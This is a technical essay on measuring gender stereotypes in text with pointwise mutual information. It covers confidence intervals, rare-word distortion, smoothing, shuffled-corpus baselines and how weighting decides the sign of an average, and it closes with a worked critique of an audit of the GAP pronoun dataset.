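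Both formulas treat co-occurrences as independent, but they often cluster within a document. One article about one nurse may contribute twenty co-occurrences of "she" and "nurse", and overlapping windows may count the same sentence several times. The intervals are therefore too narrow. When many terms are tested, about 5 out of 100 neutral terms will also have intervals that exclude zero by chance. Valentini and colleagues adjust their results for the number of tests.

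*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023) gives "nurse" a score of 1.3172 in the English Wikipedia of 2014. Undoing the logarithm gives 3.73, so "nurse" was 273% more likely to appear in the context of a female word than in the context of a male word. This compares rates, so the raw counts of female and male words around "nurse" can have a different ratio. In the 2021 Wikipedia, male words from the same lists of pronouns and nouns occur 24.8 million times and female words 8.4 million times. With that imbalance, a score of 1.3172 would mean that "nurse" co-occurs with female words only about 1.26 times as often as with male words.

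The same study found a statistically significant gender lean for "nurture" but not for its rarer synonym "nourish". An auditor who tested only "nourish" could not have told whether the word was neutral or there was too little data to detect a lean, so an interval that includes zero isn't evidence that a term is free of stereotypes.

These intervals also don't account for the choice of gendered words. Studies based on word embeddings often test significance by shuffling words between the female and male lists and checking whether a random split gives an equally large score. That test cannot estimate uncertainty when each list has only one word, whereas the PMI interval works for "she" and "he" alone. In a test on androgynous first names, the shuffling method found a significant lean in only one name, while the PMI method found one in most of them. The shuffling method measures variation across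 the listed words, while the PMI method measures random variation in the counts, so a narrow PMI interval for "she" against "he" does not guarantee that "her" against "his" would give the same result.

### Why rare terms reach the extremes

The term's frequency cancels from the formula, but chance can still push the score further when the term is rare. If a term appears only once in the four-word corpus, next to "she", all of its co-occurrences are with "she", so its PMI is 0.92, the maximum for any term. A term that appears 500 times would need all 500 occurrences to be with "she" to reach that score.

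Chance distorts the score mainly through the rarer pronoun. "She" makes up 23% of all uses of "he" and "she" in the 2021 Wikipedia. If a neutral term has ten co-occurrences with the two pronouns, the probability that none is with "she" is 0.77 to the tenth power, or about 7%. With 50 co-occurrences, the probability falls to about two in a million. The probability of the reverse, ten co-occurrences with "she" and none with "he", is less than one in a million. In a corpus with more male pronouns, chance will therefore make many rare terms look exclusively male and hardly any look exclusively female.

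Word pairs that never occur together score minus infinity, and they are common when the vocabulary is large. Salle and Villavicencio (2019), in *Why So Down?*, sampled 100,000 word pairs while training word embeddings on 3.8 billion words of Wikipedia, and 41.7% of the pairs never occurred within two words of each other. All such pairs get the same score, even though finding no co-occurrences of "she" with a term could easily be chance if 0.4 were expected under independence, but would be very unlikely by chance if 120 were expected.

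Rankings suffer most, because they select the extremes. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, ranked the labels that software had attached to millions of photographs by how differently they were associated with "man" and "woman". They compared several scores, including the difference in PMI. The table shows how many images carried the rarest and the most common label in each top 100:

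| Ranked by | Rarest label | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in PMI | 15 | 10,551 |
| Difference in probability | 6,104 | 785,045 |
| Difference in normalised PMI | 34 | 270,748 |

"Dido Flip", a hairstyle label on 140 images, was near the top of the PMI ranking for women. Aka and colleagues explain that a rare label can reach a very large ratio because a single image is in the denominator. Subtracting the two probabilities instead of dividing them favors common labels, because only they can have a large difference in probability. For example, a job that makes up 0.02% of the "she" contexts and 0.002% of the "he" contexts is ten times as common with "she", but the difference is only 0.018 percentage points.

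Chance also inflates averages of absolute scores. A neutral term with ten co-occurrences for each gender has a standard error of 0.45, so the average absolute score over many such terms would be about 0.36 even in a corpus without stereotypes. This average falls as the amount of text grows, so comparing texts of different lengths is risky. Qian and colleagues report that an ordinary model amplified the bias in its training data, from 0.213 to 0.282 when measured on shares. But they measured bias in about 8.25 million words of training data and 5 million words of model output, so some of the increase could be noise. Their comparison between models is safer, because each model wrote the same amount.

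### Minimum counts, smoothing and variants of PMI

The simplest remedy is to ignore rare words. Qian requires more than 10 co-occurrences with gendered words, and Qian and colleagues require more than 20. Valentini and colleagues instead require words to occur at least 100 times in the corpus, whether or not they are near a gendered word. Thresholds this low remove the most extreme scores but leave a lot of noise. For example, Qian's lists of the most biased words include "necessarily", "bread" and "five", which lean female in novels by men but express no obvious stereotype.

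Applying the minimum count to each pronoun separately would discard an occupation that appears 400 times with "he" and never with "she", though it may be the most stereotyped term in the corpus. A minimum on the combined count treats both pronouns alike and can keep such terms.

Additive smoothing adds a small number to every count, so that no count is zero and every score is finite. Turney and Littman added 0.01. Valentini and colleagues also used 0.01 for their Wikipedia experiments, but *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* uses 0.5. The amount may look like a technicality, but it can decide the ranking. Suppose that "he" and "she" have equally many contexts, and compare a thinly attested term with a well-attested one:

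| Co-occurrences | Score after adding 0.01 | Score after adding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with "she", 8 with "he" | −6.69 | −2.83 |
| 10 with "she", 1,000 with "he" | −4.60 | −4.56 |

The term with eight co-occurrences appears more strongly male than the term with over a thousand when the constant is 0.01, but less strongly male when it is 0.5. The second term's score hardly changes, while the first term's score depends mostly on the constant, which the auditor chose arbitrarily.

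Smoothing can also create a lean when one pronoun is more common. Adding the same amount to both counts moves their ratio towards one to one, but a neutral term in Wikipedia has a ratio of one "she" to 3.36 "he". If a term has counts of 1 and 3.36, adding 0.5 to each raises its difference score from zero to 0.27, which is a female lean. A term that never appears with either pronoun scores 1.21 after the same smoothing. An auditor can avoid this by adding amounts in proportion to the pronoun totals, such as 0.23 for "she" and 0.77 for "he".

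Replacing negative scores with zero, which linguists call positive PMI, also removes minus infinity. In the four-word example, it changes the difference score of "engineer" from −1.79 to −0.41 and that of "nurse" from 1.79 to 0.69. The two leans were equally strong but become unequal because the remaining scores have different maximums. The distortion can be worse with whole-corpus totals. In the invented corpus of 100,000 sentences, "nurse" scored −2.30 with "he" and −0.51 with "she". Positive PMI sets both to zero, so the difference score is also zero, even though "nurse" occurs four times as often with "she" as with "he".

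Salle and Villavicencio found that positive PMI works well for building word embeddings, where negative scores carried mostly grammatical information. That doesn't justify using positive PMI for stereotype audits. They also tried replacing every score below −2 with −2. This floor keeps moderately negative scores and removes the infinities, but it gives the same score to words that appear together far less often than chance predicts and words that never appear together.

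Normalised PMI divides the score of a pair by the negative logarithm of the pair's probability:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(g,t)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(g,t)}{-\log P(g,t)}$$

Normalised PMI runs from −1 for words that never occur together, through 0 for independent words, to 1 for words that always occur together. Rare pairs have a large denominator, so their scores shrink. In the photograph rankings, this lets common labels into the top 100. "Long Hair", on 56,832 images, appears near "Dido Flip" in the ranking for women. Aka and colleagues prefer normalised PMI for this reason.

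With normalised PMI, a word's overall frequency no longer cancels out of the difference score. In the four-word example, "engineer" has a normalised difference of −0.71. A job with the same nine-to-one split but a tenth as many co-occurrences would score −0.35, if the pronoun shares stayed the same. Some caution about the rarer job is reasonable, but the reduction depends on its share of the table, not on the amount of evidence. In a corpus a thousand times larger with the same proportions, there would be ample evidence for both jobs, but the rarer one would still score half as much.

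A better way to compare common and rare terms is to keep the difference score and rank terms by the end of the confidence interval nearest to zero. The term with counts of 30 and 10 would then rank on 0.40, and the term with 3 and 1 would drop out because its interval includes zero. The ranking then depends on how much evidence there is, although zero counts still have to be dealt with.

### Shuffled Wikipedia

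Another way to find out how much of a score is chance is to compute it on text whose words are in random order. Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in a 2021 Wikipedia corpus of about 1.7 billion words. Shuffling kept every word's frequency, so "he" was still more than three times as common as "she", but it removed any real connection between a word and its neighbours. A sound measure of stereotyped contexts should therefore show no bias in the shuffled text.

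They made five shuffled versions, scored about 222,000 words in each, and averaged the five scores for each word. One measure was the difference between a word's PMI with a list of female words and its PMI with a list of male words, using a window of ten. The others used two common kinds of embedding, skip-gram and GloVe. The embedding-based score is a word's average similarity to the female words minus its average similarity to the male words.

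Both embedding methods produced gender associations in the shuffled Wikipedia, where there were none to find. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences leaned strongly male, and the lean grew with frequency. GloVe also made rare words lean female. The same patterns appear in the unshuffled Wikipedia, so a researcher could easily mistake them for facts about how people write.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, produced similar errors by deleting random sentences that contained "he". The remaining sentences used "he" in the same kinds of context, so the stereotypes in the text had not changed. Yet when "he" became rare enough, GloVe gave "war" and "battle" higher female scores than "hostess", and "lioness" could appear more male than "wrestler". In principle, this deletion only adds noise to the PMI difference score, because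 it does not change the share of "he" contexts that contain a given term. A log ratio of raw counts, however, would shift by about 7 when "he" fell from 11.8 million occurrences to 10,000.

PMI did much better on the shuffled text, with no clear dependence on frequency. But it leaned slightly towards male words at every frequency, in both the shuffled and the original Wikipedia. Valentini and colleagues suggest that this lean arises because there are more male words than female ones.

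Logarithms partly explain the lean. Suppose a neutral term should occur 4 times near female words and 12 times near male words. If chance makes the female count 2 or 6 instead of 4, the logs of the ratios are −0.69 and 0.41, which average −0.14. If it makes the male count 9 or 15 instead of 12, the average is only −0.03. Random variation therefore lowers the female score more than the male score, and the small smoothing constant of 0.01 widens this gap whenever the female count is zero. The effect fades as counts grow, so it can't explain the lean among very common words.

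A small male lean in a corpus with more male words is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype. As a baseline, the auditor can shuffle the same corpus and check that a term's score is well outside the range of scores that similar terms receive in the shuffled text. Even this test is lenient, because shuffling breaks up the clumps of words that real articles create. Scores will therefore vary more by chance in the original text than in the shuffled text.

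## How to read positive and negative averages

Many audits report a category average, the mean PMI over a list of terms such as all male-stereotyped occupations. Its sign is easy to misread. Suppose that an auditor lists "engineer" and "manager" as male-stereotyped, and "nurse" and "teacher" as female-stereotyped. The four-word example then gives these averages, where "pooled" means averaged over both pronouns:

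| List | with "he" | with "she" | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer, manager | 0.20 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| nurse, teacher | −0.75 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

All three numbers in the first row are computed from the same 700 co-occurrences. With "he", the matched pronoun (the one that fits the stereotype of the list), the average is positive because "engineer" occurs with "he" more often than expected. With "she", the average is negative for the same reason. A reader who sees only "average PMI for male occupations: −0.25" could conclude that the corpus contradicts the stereotype, even though the corpus follows it. To interpret the sign, a reader needs to know which pronoun, terms and weights went into the average.

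### What a plain mean measures

PMI is the logarithm of a ratio, and the mean of several logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean. For a list of *n* terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\mathrm{PMI}(g,t)=\log\left(\prod_{t}\frac{P(t\mid g)}{P(t)}\right)^{1/n}$$

"Engineer" and "manager" have observed-to-expected co-occurrence ratios of 0.25 and 1 with "she". The geometric mean of these ratios is the square root of 0.25 × 1, which is 0.5, so the average PMI is ln 0.5, or −0.69. When the two jobs are taken together, the corpus has 190 co-occurrences with "she", which is 68%, rather than half, of the 280 that independence predicts (40% of 700).

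The two figures differ because a plain mean gives every term equal weight. "Engineer" would still count for half of the average if it had 3 co-occurrences instead of 300. Aka and colleagues show that the difference in PMI changes at a rate of one divided by the pair's probability, so the same change in probability moves a rare pair's score further than a common pair's. Suppose an editor changes ten "he" to "she" near "engineer" and ten "she" to "he" near "manager". Every total stays the same, and so does the combined number of times "she" appears near the two jobs. But the PMI of "engineer" with "she" rises by 0.29 while that of "manager" falls by only 0.06, so the average rises from −0.69 to −0.58.

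An alternative is to treat the whole list as a single unit. Valentini and colleagues define PMI between two lists this way, counting any word from one list near any word from the other. For the male-stereotyped list and "she", the ratio is 190/280 and the score is −0.39. The Billion Word Benchmark scores in the discussion of closed totals were also calculated this way. A single common job can dominate such a score, as "manager" does here with 160 of the 190 co-occurrences. The plain mean better describes the typical term on a list, while the single-unit score better describes the text that a reader or a model will encounter.

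### How the weights decide the sign

An auditor can also weight each term by how common it is, either in the whole table, P(*t*), or among the co-occurrences of one pronoun, P(*t* | pronoun). For all four terms, the averages are:

| Weights | with "he" | with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| P(*t* \| pronoun) | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| P(*t*) | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Equal | −0.27 | −0.07 |

The signs in the first two rows carry no information about stereotypes because, with closed totals and the full list of terms, an average weighted by P(*t* | pronoun) is never negative and one weighted by P(*t*) is never positive.

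The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. Write *r* for a term's ratio, P(*t* | *g*)/P(*t*), so that its PMI is ln *r*. Weighting by P(*t*) gives

$$\sum_t P(t)\ln r_t\;\le\;\sum_t P(t)\,(r_t-1)=\sum_t P(t\mid g)-\sum_t P(t)=1-1=0$$

For the other weights, apply the same fact to 1/*r*. It shows that ln *r* is never less than 1 − 1/*r*, so

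$$\sum_t P(t\mid g)\ln r_t\;\ge\;\sum_t P(t\mid g)\left(1-\frac{1}{r_t}\right)=\sum_t P(t\mid g)-\sum_t P(t)=0$$

Weighting by P(*t* | "he") puts extra weight on the jobs that appear disproportionately often with "he", which are the ones with positive scores. Weighting by P(*t*) removes that extra weight, and the logarithm then pulls the average down, because a ratio of 0.5 scores −0.69 while a ratio of 1.5 scores only 0.41. Both averages are zero only if the pronoun's co-occurrences are spread over the terms exactly as the whole table's are. Both proofs rely on probabilities that sum to 1 over the listed terms, so they don't apply to whole-corpus totals.

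*Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) credits Woodward and Fano with observing that single scores can be negative but their average, weighted by conditional probability, cannot. Neuroscientists use the same average to measure how much a nerve cell's response reveals about one stimulus. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* calls it "specific surprise" and notes that it averages to the mutual information. In the four-word example, 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.20 gives the MI of 0.13.

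Palomar and Verdú (2008), in *Lautum Information*, swap the observed and independent distributions in the formula for MI and call the result lautum information ("lautum" is "mutual" spelled backwards, and Latin for "elegant"). It equals minus the average PMI when each pair has weight P(*g*)P(*t*). They prove that lautum information is never negative, so this average is never positive. In the example, the average is −0.16. They also warn that MI must be small when one of the two variables has little uncertainty, and may then be hard to tell from estimation noise. In a pronoun audit with a 60 to 40 split between two pronouns, MI cannot exceed 0.67 in natural logs, so 0.13 is about a fifth of the maximum.

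An average that weights every term equally can be positive or negative. Suppose "engineer" becomes ten times as common, with 2,700 co-occurrences with "he" and 300 with "she", and nothing else changes. Each job keeps its own split between the pronouns, but the unweighted average for "she" over all four terms rises from −0.07 to 0.72. This happens because "she" now makes up only 18% of the table, so the other three jobs look strongly female by comparison, while "engineer" still counts as one term in four.

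For part of the list, no choice of weights fixes the sign. Here are the results for "engineer" and "manager" alone:

| Method | with "he" | with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights P(*t* \| pronoun) | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| List as one unit | 0.19 | −0.39 |
| Weights P(*t*) | 0.17 | −0.59 |
| Equal weights | 0.20 | −0.69 |

The single-unit score always lies between the two frequency-weighted averages, or equals them. All four methods give the same direction here, but the shortage of "she" is three times as large with equal weights as with P(*t* | pronoun) weights.

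Auditors could instead give more weight to terms whose scores are more precise. When Valentini and colleagues did this, the correlation between Wikipedia scores and real proportions of women rose from 0.69 to 0.79 for occupations, but fell from 0.78 to 0.75 for androgynous first names. In a category average, precision weights can understate the stereotype an auditor is looking for, because a job that rarely occurs with "she" has an imprecise score and so gets little weight. In the example, "manager" would count five times as much as "engineer", and the average difference score for the male-stereotyped list would shrink from −0.90 to −0.29.

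### Averaging over both pronouns

Some audits average over pronouns as well as terms. If the two pronouns are equally common overall, a term's two ratios always add up to 2. A term that occurs with "he" 80% of the time has ratios of 1.6 and 0.4. Their geometric mean is 0.8, and its logarithm is −0.22. In general, if *s* is the share of one pronoun,

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln(2s)+\ln\big(2(1-s)\big)\right]=\tfrac12\ln\big(4s(1-s)\big)$$

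The product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at an even split, where the average is zero, so the average can never be positive. A 60/40 split gives −0.02 and a 90/10 split gives −0.51. Swapping the pronouns gives the same result, so a negative pooled average shows imbalance but not its direction, such as whether "engineer" appears more often with "he" or "she".

If one pronoun is more common than the other, the pooled average can be positive, but it is no easier to interpret. In the Billion Word Benchmark, where 79% of the pronouns are male, an occupation split evenly between the genders would score −0.46 with male pronouns and 0.87 with female ones, for a pooled average of 0.21. The positive sign means only that the occupation is closer to an even split than the corpus is. In the four-word example, "teacher" and "manager" both have a pooled average of exactly zero, although "teacher" leans towards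 "she" and "manager" towards neither pronoun.

Weighting a term's two scores by the pronouns' overall shares removes the positive values, by the same proof as before with pronouns in place of terms:

$$P(\text{he})\,\mathrm{PMI}(\text{he},t)+P(\text{she})\,\mathrm{PMI}(\text{she},t)\le 0$$

This inequality holds for every term, so it also holds for the average of any list, provided that each term has the same weight in the averages with "he" and "she". The two averages therefore can't both be positive, but they can both be negative.

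### A table of readings

The table below applies to a male-stereotyped list with two pronouns, closed totals, equal weights and no missing pairs. Swapping "he" and "she" gives the table for a female-stereotyped list.

| Average | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pronoun ("he") | The list leans the way the stereotype predicts. The average with "she" must be negative. | If the average with "she" is positive, the list leans against the stereotype. If that is negative too, the list is mixed. |
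| Opposite pronoun ("she") | The list leans against the stereotype. The average with "he" must be negative. | If the average with "he" is positive, the list leans the way the stereotype predicts. If that is negative too, the list is mixed. |
| Pooled | On average, the terms are closer to an even split than the table as a whole. | On average, the terms are further from an even split than the table as a whole. The direction is unknown. |

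A mixed list contains some terms that lean towards "he" and others that lean towards "she". The full list of four jobs is mixed, and its averages are −0.27 and −0.07.

Small negative averages can also come from chance, as in the shuffled Wikipedia, because random variation in counts lowers their logarithms more than it raises them. In a corpus with six "he" to every four "she", a neutral term with 20 co-occurrences has an expected PMI with "she" of about −0.04. Including more such terms makes the average steadier but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

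Averaging the difference scores avoids most of these ambiguities. For "engineer" and "manager", the mean of −1.79 and 0 is −0.90. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.41, so a typical listed job's share of the "she" co-occurrences is 0.41 times its share of the "he" co-occurrences. The mean still depends on the weights, but readers no longer have to compare two averages to find the direction.

Even then, the reader needs to know which pronoun comes first in the subtraction. Bordia and Bowman put female words first, so a positive score means a female lean. *GenBiT* (Sengupta, Maher and colleagues, 2021) presents a Microsoft tool, based on Bordia and Bowman's method, for measuring gender bias in datasets. But according to *Responsible-AI-Toolbox-GenBit*, the documentation of its open-source version, the tool puts male words first, so a positive score means a male lean.

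### Cancellation within a list

An average near zero may hide strong positive and negative scores. The scores of "engineer" and "teacher" with "he", for example, are 0.41 and −0.41, which average zero. Their scores with "she" are −1.39 and 0.41, which average −0.49, so words that cancel out for one pronoun may not for the other. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* suggests that in an unbiased world, words such as "intelligent" would have a PMI near zero with every gender. This standard applies to each word separately, so a list can average zero even if none of its words meet it.

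The usual remedy is to ignore the signs before averaging. Bordia and Bowman do this because a word can lean towards either gender. For Penn Treebank, using ten-word windows, they report a mean absolute score of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 1.00 for the signed scores. Normally distributed scores with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation would have a mean absolute value of 0.80. Most of the 0.83 therefore comes from words scattered in both directions rather than from a shared lean towards one gender.

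According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, Qian used an absolute average for occupations too. Such an average can't distinguish a text where every job leans male from one where half lean male and half lean female. It is also never negative, so calling it "positive" tells the reader nothing.

The Microsoft tool's main score is an absolute average over a corpus's vocabulary. Its documentation suggests thresholds above which a dataset has observable gender bias, such as 0.30 for English and 1.10 for Russian, but cautions that the ranges may vary with the type of dataset. Chance also inflates absolute averages. If each co-occurrence counts equally, neutral words with about 14 co-occurrences for each gender would reach the English threshold by chance alone. The documentation recommends at least 400 documents and 600 different words, but neither minimum guarantees enough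 co-occurrences for each word.

Printing the signed and absolute averages together shows when positive and negative scores cancel out. The difference scores in the four-word example are −1.79, 0, 1.79 and 0.81, so the signed average is 0.20 and the absolute average is 1.10. The two averages differ because the words lean in different directions. The Microsoft tool can report both, along with standard deviations and the scores of individual words. For a list of ten or twenty occupations, printing every score is even better.

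### Pairs that never occur

If a pair never co-occurs, its PMI is minus infinity, and so is any plain average that includes it. Skipping such pairs makes the average finite, but it leaves out the pairs that fall furthest below chance. This always raises the average and can turn it from negative to positive.

Suppose the 30 co-occurrences of "engineer" with "she" all switch to "he". The stereotype is now absolute. "She" makes up 37% of the table and 40% of the co-occurrences with "manager", which therefore scores 0.08. If the program skips "engineer", the average for "she" over the male-stereotyped list is that same 0.08:

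| Male-stereotyped list | 30 "engineer" pairs with "she" | None, pair skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Average with "he" | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Average with "she" | −0.69 | 0.08 |
| Pooled average | −0.25 | 0.16 |

Both pronouns now have positive averages, which can't happen with closed totals when the averages include every pair. Two positive averages are therefore a sign that pairs are missing, that the terms' weights differ between the pronouns, or that the auditor used whole-corpus totals.

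Giving the missing pair a score of zero is hardly better, because a zero score means that the two words are independent, not that they never occur together. The average for "she" would be 0.04. Setting a minimum count for each pair has a similar effect to skipping pairs that never occur, because among pairs with the same expected count, it removes the ones with the lowest scores. Weighting by P(*t* | pronoun) keeps the average finite, since a pair that never occurs has no weight. But the auditor then can't tell from the average that "she" is absent near "engineer" without also looking at "he".

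Smoothing keeps the pair in the average. Sengupta and colleagues add 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of different words in the dataset. If a term had 8 male co-occurrences and no female ones, the log ratio of its raw counts would be 8.5 in a dataset with 600 different words and 13.1 in one with 60,000. An average of ten terms that included this one would differ by 0.46 between the datasets, even if all the counts were the same. An auditor can check how much the added constant matters by computing the average with two different values of it.

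### What a report needs to state

*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024), a study of when people mention gender in writing about jobs, is a good model for reporting units and margins. It sorted jobs into female-coded and male-coded groups by comparing their word embeddings with those of gendered words. On Reddit, the average mutual information was 0.0187 ± 0.0024 bits for female-coded jobs and 0.0026 ± 0.00003 bits for male-coded ones. On Wikipedia, the figures were 0.0161 ± 0.0012 and 0.0037 ± 0.00013 bits. Readers can convert the bits to natural logs, and they can see that the gap between the groups is far larger than the margins. Mutual information has no direction, so the larger figures show a stronger dependence for female-coded jobs but don't show a lean towards women.

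A PMI average needs more explanation because its sign depends on more choices. For the male-stereotyped list in the four-word example, a complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pronoun | "she" alone, not pooled |
| Terms | engineer, manager |
| Totals | closed, over four terms and two pronouns |
| Weights | equal |
| Logarithm | natural |
| Zeros | no pair had a count of zero, nothing added |
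| Counts | engineer 30 with "she" and 270 with "he"; manager 160 and 240 |
| Average PMI | −0.69 |
| 95% interval | −0.85 to −0.54 |

The counts are the most useful item, because a reader can use them to recompute the average with a different pronoun, weights or log base. In this example, the reader would also need the pronoun totals, 600 and 400.

For real text, this interval would be too narrow, because co-occurrences cluster within documents. A safer method is to draw as many documents as the corpus contains, at random and with replacement, and compute the average again. After a thousand such samples, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. This interval accounts for the clustering because each document's co-occurrences stay together when it is sampled.

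## A worked case: the audit of the GAP pronoun dataset

In their audit of GAP, Zhang and colleagues report an average PMI of −0.0778 for male-stereotyped occupations and take it to mean that few sentences in GAP link women with technical or authoritative jobs. They don't state which pronoun the average covers, what base the logarithm has, or how they treated pairs of words that never occur together. A reader can work out some of this from the other numbers they published.

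### Balanced pronouns, unbalanced passages

*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced GAP as a test for coreference systems. It has 4,454 passages from English Wikipedia, each with an ambiguous pronoun and two names of the same gender. In one passage, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". The system has to identify which woman "she" refers to, though in some passages the pronoun refers to neither of the people named.

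Half of the ambiguous pronouns in GAP are masculine and half are feminine. Webster and colleagues found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one when they searched Wikipedia for suitable passages, so they oversampled the feminine ones. They noticed that many of these referred to characters in film and television. Annotators found many feminine passages in which both names belonged to the same woman, such as a stage name and a married name. Webster and colleagues discarded these passages, removed masculine ones to restore the balance, and kept at most one passage per article for each pronoun form.

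GAP has equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, but the passages around them differ. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, marked every personal name in the 2,000 test passages. Masculine passages had 5.55 names on average and feminine ones 6.30, and the correct name tended to be further from the pronoun in feminine passages. A program that picks a name at random has no gender bias, yet it was right only 85% as often on feminine passages as on masculine ones. When Kocijan and colleagues weighted the passages to even out both differences, this ratio rose to 1.00. The ratios for most of the 16 coreference models they tested changed only slightly, so these differences don't explain much of those models' gender gaps.

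A typical passage contains five or six names, which is a problem for a PMI audit because an occupation word may well describe someone other than the person the pronoun refers to. Fictional characters are another problem. If "nurse" appears near "she" in a plot summary, the stereotype may come from a scriptwriter rather than from how Wikipedia's editors describe real women.

### The lists, counts and scores

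Zhang and colleagues scored 69 terms:

| | Male-stereotyped | Female-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | architect, CEO, construction, director, doctor, driver, engineer, lawyer, manager, mechanic, officer, pilot, president, professor, programmer, scientist | caregiver, counselor, hairdresser, housekeeper, librarian, maid, nanny, nurse, receptionist, secretary, social worker, teacher, waitress |
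| Roles | authority, boss, chief, commander, expert, head, leader, master, owner, professional | advisor, assistant, caretaker, coordinator, guide, helper, mentor, nurturer, supporter, volunteer |
| Traits | ambitious, analytical, assertive, competitive, confident, decisive, logical, powerful, rational, strong | caring, compassionate, emotional, empathetic, gentle, intuitive, kind, nurturing, patient, sensitive |

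Some of these words are awkward choices for Wikipedia. "Construction" names an industry, not a worker. "Driver" will match racing drivers, and "secretary" will match secretaries of state.

Masculine pronouns co-occur 702 times with the male-stereotyped occupations and 672 times with the male-stereotyped roles. Zhang and colleagues don't give the matching counts for feminine pronouns, so neither number shows that these words occur more with one gender than the other. If feminine pronouns also co-occurred 702 times with those occupations, the list as a whole would favor neither gender.

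For female-stereotyped traits, the audit gives both counts, 170 with feminine pronouns and 98 with masculine ones. Because GAP has equal numbers of feminine and masculine pronouns, the ratio of 1.73 is easy to interpret. Its 95% interval runs from 1.35 to 2.22 if the co-occurrences are independent. This is the audit's best evidence of a stereotype, although one or two common words could account for most of it. "Kind" and "patient" also have meanings that aren't traits.

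The published PMI scores convert to these ratios of observed to expected co-occurrences:

| | PMI | Ratio, natural logs | Ratio, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-stereotyped traits, average | 0.2403 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Female-stereotyped occupations, average | 0.1428 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Female-stereotyped roles, average | 0.0613 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Male-stereotyped occupations, average | −0.0778 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
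| "librarian" and "caretaker", feminine pronouns | 1.62 | 5.05 | 3.07 |
| "driver", masculine pronouns | 1.50 | 4.48 | 2.83 |
| "mechanic", masculine pronouns | 1.22 | 3.39 | 2.33 |

Zhang and colleagues do not state the averages for male-stereotyped roles and traits in their text. But they write that male-stereotyped occupations are the only category with a negative average, and that the female-stereotyped list scores higher in every category. The average for male-stereotyped roles must therefore lie between 0 and 0.0613, and that for traits between 0 and 0.2403.

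Natural logs are the more likely base. *Fairness in Language Models*, a tutorial by four of the survey's authors (Wang, Zhang and colleagues), gives the mutual information of another dataset in "nats", the unit for natural logs. This is only weak evidence about GAP, but the choice of base makes little difference to the averages. In either base, the count for the typical male-stereotyped occupation is 5% to 7% below the expected number.

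### What the highest scores imply about the totals

The following checks are inferences from the published numbers, not findings of Zhang and colleagues.

With closed totals and two equally common pronouns, no score can exceed 0.69 in natural logs or 1 in base 2, but all four top scores do. Unequal pronoun frequencies can't explain this either. In natural logs, a score of 1.62 is possible only if its pronoun has at most 19.8% of the co-occurrences, and a score of 1.50 only if the other pronoun has at most 22.3%. Together, the two pronouns could have at most 42% of the co-occurrences, or 68% if the scores are in base 2. Their shares would add up to 100% if the table contained only these two pronouns, so the totals must include something else.

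The other pronoun forms are the most likely explanation for the high scores. With capitalized and lowercase forms combined, the shares that Zhang and colleagues list for GAP are 29.6% for "her", 26.8% for "his", 20.5% for "she", 18.2% for "he" and 4.9% for "him". If their program scored each form separately, the ceiling for "she" would be about 1.58. "Librarian" and "caretaker" both score 1.62, which would be the exact ceiling if "she" made up 19.8% of co-occurrences with listed terms, slightly less than its 20.5% share of all pronouns. The two unrelated words would then have the same score because each appeared only with "she". Whole-corpus totals could also produce high scores, but the survey's own formula uses closed totals.

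If the program treated the forms separately, the top scores exaggerate the stereotype. A word that appeared only with feminine pronouns, in the usual mix of "she" and "her", would score 0.69 with "she". The other 0.93 of the score for "librarian" would come from the absence of "her", which has nothing to do with gender. That absence would also suggest very small counts, because "she" makes up only 41% of the feminine pronouns in GAP. A word with five feminine co-occurrences has about a 1% chance of having all five with "she". "Librarian" and "caretaker" may have occurred only once or twice each.

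The reported pronoun totals are also inconsistent. The feminine forms that Zhang and colleagues list add up to 50.1% and the masculine forms to 49.9%, in line with the even split that Webster and colleagues built into GAP. Yet Zhang and colleagues give the totals as 42.8% feminine and 48.5% masculine, which leaves 8.7% of the pronouns unaccounted for, and conclude that GAP has a mild male majority.

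Zhang and colleagues report a related figure that also can't be right for two categories. They compare GAP with Wikipedia biographies, which they put at 25% female and 75% male, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They report 3.8490, but the divergence from a 25/75 split can't exceed 1.39 in natural logs or 2 in base 2, and an even split gives only 0.14 or 0.21. Their program may have put some pronouns in a third category that hardly exists in the Wikipedia figures. If the PMI counts came from the same program, those counts may be missing some pronouns too.

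### Three readings of the negative average

Zhang and colleagues infer from the −0.0778 "a scarcity of sentences linking female pronouns with technical or authoritative professions". Whether that follows depends on which pronouns went into the average. To compare the possibilities, suppose that GAP's masculine and feminine pronouns are the only two categories, that they are equally common, and that every job on the list has the same split between them. With natural logs, the average then implies:

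| Pronouns in the average | Split for each job | Feminine co-occurrences, given 702 masculine | Scarcity of women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 46% masculine, 54% feminine | about 820 | No, a slight surplus |
| Feminine | 54% masculine, 46% feminine | about 600 | Yes, a slight one |
| Both, pooled | 69% to 31%, in either direction | about 320 or 1,560 | Unknown |

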